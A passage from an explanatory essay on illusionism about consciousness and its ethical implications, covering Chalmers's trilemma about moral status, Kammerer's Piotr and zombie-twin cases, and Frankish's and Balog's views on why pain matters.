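Success would still give some reason to prefer materialism, because dualism would add something the explanation did not need. It would not favour one kind of materialist over the other, since both accept the same brain processes. To help choose between them, experiments would have to show what people mean when they say that something hurts. If people called a pain simple only after someone raised the question, that would support the weak illusionist's view that simplicity is not part of the ordinary concept. Chalmers's view that simplicity is part of the concept would gain support if young children treated pains as simple and non-physical as soon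 as they could talk about them.

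## What each view implies for suffering and moral status

Most people think a toothache is bad because of how it feels. Strong illusionists say that nothing has felt qualities, so they need another account of what is bad about a toothache and of why it matters whether an animal is in pain.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Most people think that dogs have it and cups do not. Chalmers discussed the topic in a December 2019 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, and said that nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims:

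1. Consciousness is required for moral status.
2. Consciousness is entirely an illusion.
3. Some beings have moral status.

Chalmers gives up the second claim because he thinks illusionism is false. Reductive materialists, including those who are weak illusionists, give it up too. Anyone who gives up the third has to say that nobody matters morally. Chalmers finds that very hard to accept, and in 2019 he knew of no illusionist who accepted it. He thinks illusionists should give up the first claim and treat it as another false intuition that accompanies the illusion of consciousness.

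Frankish says that consciousness exists and has value, but he means functional consciousness. If the three claims are about phenomenal consciousness, he too rejects the first.

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, tests the first claim by imagining a runaway trolley that will kill whoever is on one of two tracks. He is sure that we should save one conscious human rather than one zombie, and fairly sure that we should save the human rather than five zombies. His intuitions are unclear when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong to think that zombies do not matter. He is inclined to accept the first claim but says it would not be unreasonable to reject it.

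People who aren't illusionists can also reject the claim that moral status requires phenomenal consciousness. In a December 2025 interview summarized by Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests that a being without phenomenal consciousness might deserve moral consideration because it has desires or autonomy.

Illusionists can therefore give up the first claim without denying anything obvious. But phenomenal consciousness could still matter a great deal even if moral status doesn't require it, which creates a further problem for them.

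### Kammerer's normative challenge

In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer describes a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable. He cannot move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten the pain, which has no lasting effect on him. The pain is clearly bad, and it seems bad because of how it feels.

Kammerer is an illusionist, so he thinks that nobody has ever had phenomenal pain. He argues that illusionists can still agree that Piotr's pain would be bad, just as people who do not believe in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening. The challenge for illusionists is to decide which of two claims they accept:

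- **Phenomenal Value:** some familiar felt qualities, such as the way pain hurts, would be enough to make a situation good or bad in itself.
- **Exclusive Phenomenal Value:** this is true, and nothing else that actually exists is enough to make a situation good or bad in itself.

| Option for illusionists | Phenomenal Value | Exclusive Phenomenal Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilist | Accept | Accept | Nothing is good or bad in itself |
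| Moderate | Accept | Reject | Pain can be bad, but probably less bad than people think |
| Conservative | Reject | Reject | Pain can be as bad as people think, but illusionists must explain why Phenomenal Value seems true |

The moderate option probably makes pain less bad, as a comparison between Piotr and his zombie twin suggests. For an hour every night, the twin is in the same physical and functional state as Piotr. He judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to stop, but he feels nothing. Kammerer has some sympathy for the twin but judges that his state is less bad than Piotr's. If the two states were equally bad, the felt quality of Piotr's pain and the twin's functional state would each have to be enough to produce exactly the same amount of badness, and the same would have to be true of every other pain. Kammerer calls this an "amazing coincidence".

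According to illusionists, everyone is in the twin's position. So if Kammerer is right, real pain is less bad than people think, and torture and factory farming may be less bad too. If only pleasure and pain matter, illusionists could reduce the value of both by the same proportion, which would leave every comparison unchanged. But if something else also matters, such as natural beauty, pain would count for less relative to it.

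Kammerer leans towards the moderate option. He thinks it would be strange if such a radical change in our view of the mind left our view of what is valuable unchanged.

### What could make pain bad if it has no felt quality

Illusionists can say that pain is bad because people dislike it and want it to stop. Dislikes and desires can be functional states, so illusionists can accept that they exist. In support of this view, it seems doubtful that pain is bad for a masochist who enjoys it and wants it to continue.

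Kammerer tests this answer with a third character, Andrei, who is in the same functional state as Piotr but feels only bliss. If functional dislike is what makes pain bad, Andrei's hour is as bad as Piotr's. Kammerer finds this intuitively unacceptable. He suspects that people who find the answer plausible are thinking of felt dislike rather than functional dislike.

Unconscious pain raises another difficulty. Surgeons use anaesthetics to prevent conscious pain, and people rarely worry about any unconscious pain that may remain in the patient's brain. But unconscious pain might also involve a frustrated desire of some kind. Carruthers, who is not an illusionist but explains the badness of pain in a similar way, accepts that conscious and unconscious pain differ less in badness than people usually think.

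Frankish thinks that the badness of severe pain consists in a wider range of reactions. Severe pain seizes people's attention, disrupts their thoughts and makes them helpless, anxious and desperate for relief. His view makes it easier to explain why unconscious pain matters less, because unconscious pain has few of these effects.

He also rejects Kammerer's comparison between Piotr and his twin. To imagine Piotr's pain, people recall the worst pain they have had and add the thought that it is phenomenal. To imagine the twin's state, they think of a few desires and judgements, which leaves out much of what happens in severe pain, so the twin seems better off. But if illusionism is true, the pain they recalled was itself a functional state, and the twin is in a state just like it. People have then imagined the same state under two descriptions, so it is no coincidence that Piotr's state and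 his twin's are equally bad.

Frankish adds that to judge how bad phenomenal pain would be on its own, we would have to imagine Piotr without the usual reactions to pain. Piotr would be relaxed, able to think calmly and free of any wish for relief, and he would not believe he was in pain. Frankish cannot imagine this state as excruciating, and he does not think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the phenomenal quality.

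Frankish explains well why zombie pain seems less bad, and he can assume illusionism when asking what follows from it. But this does not show that reactions are what make pain bad. His version of Piotr suggests that they are, while Andrei's case suggests otherwise. Both cases separate things that always occur together in real life, so people's intuitions about them are weak evidence.

A debate about beings that feel no pleasure or pain also bears on whether desires can matter in themselves. Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. Declan Smithies argued in 2025 that Vulcans have no moral status, because only feelings such as pleasure and pain can give anyone reasons to act. Chalmers replies that Vulcans have reasons to do what they judge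 important, such as advancing science. He adds that this could matter for artificial intelligence, because a system might become conscious before it could feel pleasure or pain.

If Chalmers is right that desires can matter morally even when they involve no pleasure or pain, that helps illusionists who want to explain value in terms of desires. But he does not have the intuition that a zombie's desires matter in this way. He speculates that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, in which case nothing could have value for a zombie.

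Illusionists also have to explain how people know that pain is bad. Many realists say that anyone can tell by attending to their own pain. Kammerer points out that illusionists cannot easily say this, because they think introspection is systematically wrong about pain. He is attracted to the idea that people learn it through empathy with others, but people can feel empathy for inanimate objects too. Frankish says that the belief that pain is bad is justified because it is reliably connected with the features that make pain bad. His answer assumes that those features are reactions, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that reactions make pain bad.

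### Whether believing in illusionism would be harmful

Balog thinks that illusionists cannot account for value at all, and that their view would do moral harm if it spread. She imagines Zombie-Mary, who knows everything about the human brain but has never felt anything, and so feels no horror or sadness when she sees a road accident. Balog argues that Zombie-Mary does not understand why pain is bad, because people understand moral ideas through their own experience of suffering and flourishing. If illusionists are right, everyone is like Zombie-Mary, and our moral concepts are illusory too.

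Illusionists can answer that value depends on desires and goals. Balog replies that this changes the concept of value, just as a functional definition of pain changes the concept of pain. She also worries that people who regard their feelings as illusory will come to see one another as unfeeling machines. As evidence, she cites a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, who found that the more capacity for experience people attributed to a creature, the more they wanted to avoid harming it.

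The Zombie-Mary example is less persuasive than it first appears. Balog describes her as a physical duplicate of an ordinary person, so at the scene of an accident her heart would race and she might run to help. Readers can easily imagine someone cold and detached instead, and so conclude that she could not understand morality. The study also does not show that illusionism makes people less caring, because illusionists still believe that other people and animals are in pain.

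Frankish answers that illusionists do not want to replace people's introspective picture of themselves with a scientific one. He compares the introspective picture to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful even though they do not show how the machine works. But Balog's objection to his account of value remains. If people can understand the badness of pain only through its felt quality, a list of reactions to pain leaves out what they care about.

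### Frankish's case for a less human-centred ethics

Frankish thinks illusionism would improve the way people treat animals. He argues mainly against realists who think only the creature having an experience can know what it is like. If they are right, scientists can study an animal's brain and behaviour but can never check whether it feels anything. Nor could evolution have made people's moral instincts sensitive to feelings that nobody can observe from outside.

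If an animal's experience consists in what it can detect and how it reacts, scientists can in principle find out everything about it that matters morally. Frankish suggests describing each species by its sensitivities and reactions, and placing it in a "consciousness space" with many dimensions. Some animals might have richer forms of consciousness than humans in certain respects. People would ask how to care about a creature instead of whether to care about it.

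Frankish thinks that the badness of pain lies in the pain itself, not in the illusion that it is phenomenal. An animal that has never represented its pain as phenomenal could therefore still be in great distress, so his view would not favour animals that can introspect. Introspection could make an animal's overall state worse, by causing it to worry, or better, by giving it ways to find comfort.

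Frankish accepts that research would not tell people how much weight to give an animal's suffering compared with their own. Reductive materialists can accept most of his proposal, since they too think scientists can study states such as pain. They add that some of these states have a felt quality, so they still have to say which ones.

### Why weak illusionists face similar problems

Weak illusionists believe that pain has a felt quality, so they can say that pain is bad because of how it feels. They can also accept that moral status requires consciousness. But in *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that weak illusionism still doesn't justify the usual view of why suffering matters. He starts from the materialist's dilemma and argues that sentience, by which he means the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, cannot be the basis of moral status on either strong or weak illusionism.

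Kammerer's first argument is about which animals are conscious. If introspection misrepresents pain, nothing is exactly as pain seems. The felt quality of pain must then be whatever real property best matches people's introspective judgements about it. Suppose this property is a way of making information widely available in the human brain. An octopus's brain might do something similar, but less widely and with a different arrangement of neurons. Scientists could know everything about both brains and still be unable to tell whether the octopus's state was similar enough to count. He thinks that in some such cases there would be no fact to discover, and people would have to decide how to use the word "conscious".

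Kammerer draws on earlier work by Papineau, Carruthers and Jonathan Birch. Birch points out that the property people call consciousness could be either neural or functional. In humans the two occur together, so introspection doesn't determine which one people are referring to. Another creature might clearly have the functional property but clearly lack the neural one.

If moral status depends on consciousness, it will sometimes depend on an arbitrary decision about how to use the word "conscious". Kammerer finds this unacceptable and concludes that consciousness does not give creatures their moral status. The philosopher Brian Cutter uses similar reasoning to argue against reductive materialism itself. Dualists can avoid the problem by saying that there is always a fact about whether an animal is conscious, even if nobody can discover it.

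Weak illusionists could accept that moral status has vague edges. Maturity, for example, affects how responsible people are for their actions, though no one becomes mature at a precise moment. Weak illusionists could likewise give some weight to animals that are borderline cases of consciousness. This works well if the animals differ from humans only by degree, but less well in the case Birch describes, because a creature that has one property and lacks the other is not partway along a single scale. Still, the problem concerns creatures quite unlike us, so it gives no reason to doubt that people are conscious or that their pain matters.

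Kammerer's second argument applies to human pain too. People are confident that pain is bad because it seems obviously bad when they attend to it. But weak illusionists think introspection misleads us about pain. Kammerer says that even if scientists identified exactly which brain property pain is, we would still have to ask why that property should matter so much.

A weak illusionist can reply that introspection may be right that pain is bad even if it is wrong about whether pain is simple or physical. Kammerer accepts that this is possible if people learn of pain's badness directly through introspection, but he thinks weak illusionists would then need a reason to trust introspection here. They could appeal to people's reactions to pain, as Frankish does, but then their account of pain's badness would be much like his. Balog can avoid the second argument by denying that introspection misrepresents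 pain at all. She may still face the first, because a concept that contains a human pain does not settle which states of an octopus are pains.

Kammerer says that both arguments also apply to the quasi-phenomenal states that strong illusionists accept. He recommends an ethics that does not depend on sentience, rather than concluding that animals have no moral status. He also warns against replacing sentience with another property that divides creatures into those that matter and those that do not. The biologist Marian Dawkins, whose work he discusses, suggests basing animal ethics for now on less disputed questions, such as whether animals get what they want. Desires probably have borderline cases too, but these are less troubling if moral status does not depend on a single dividing line.
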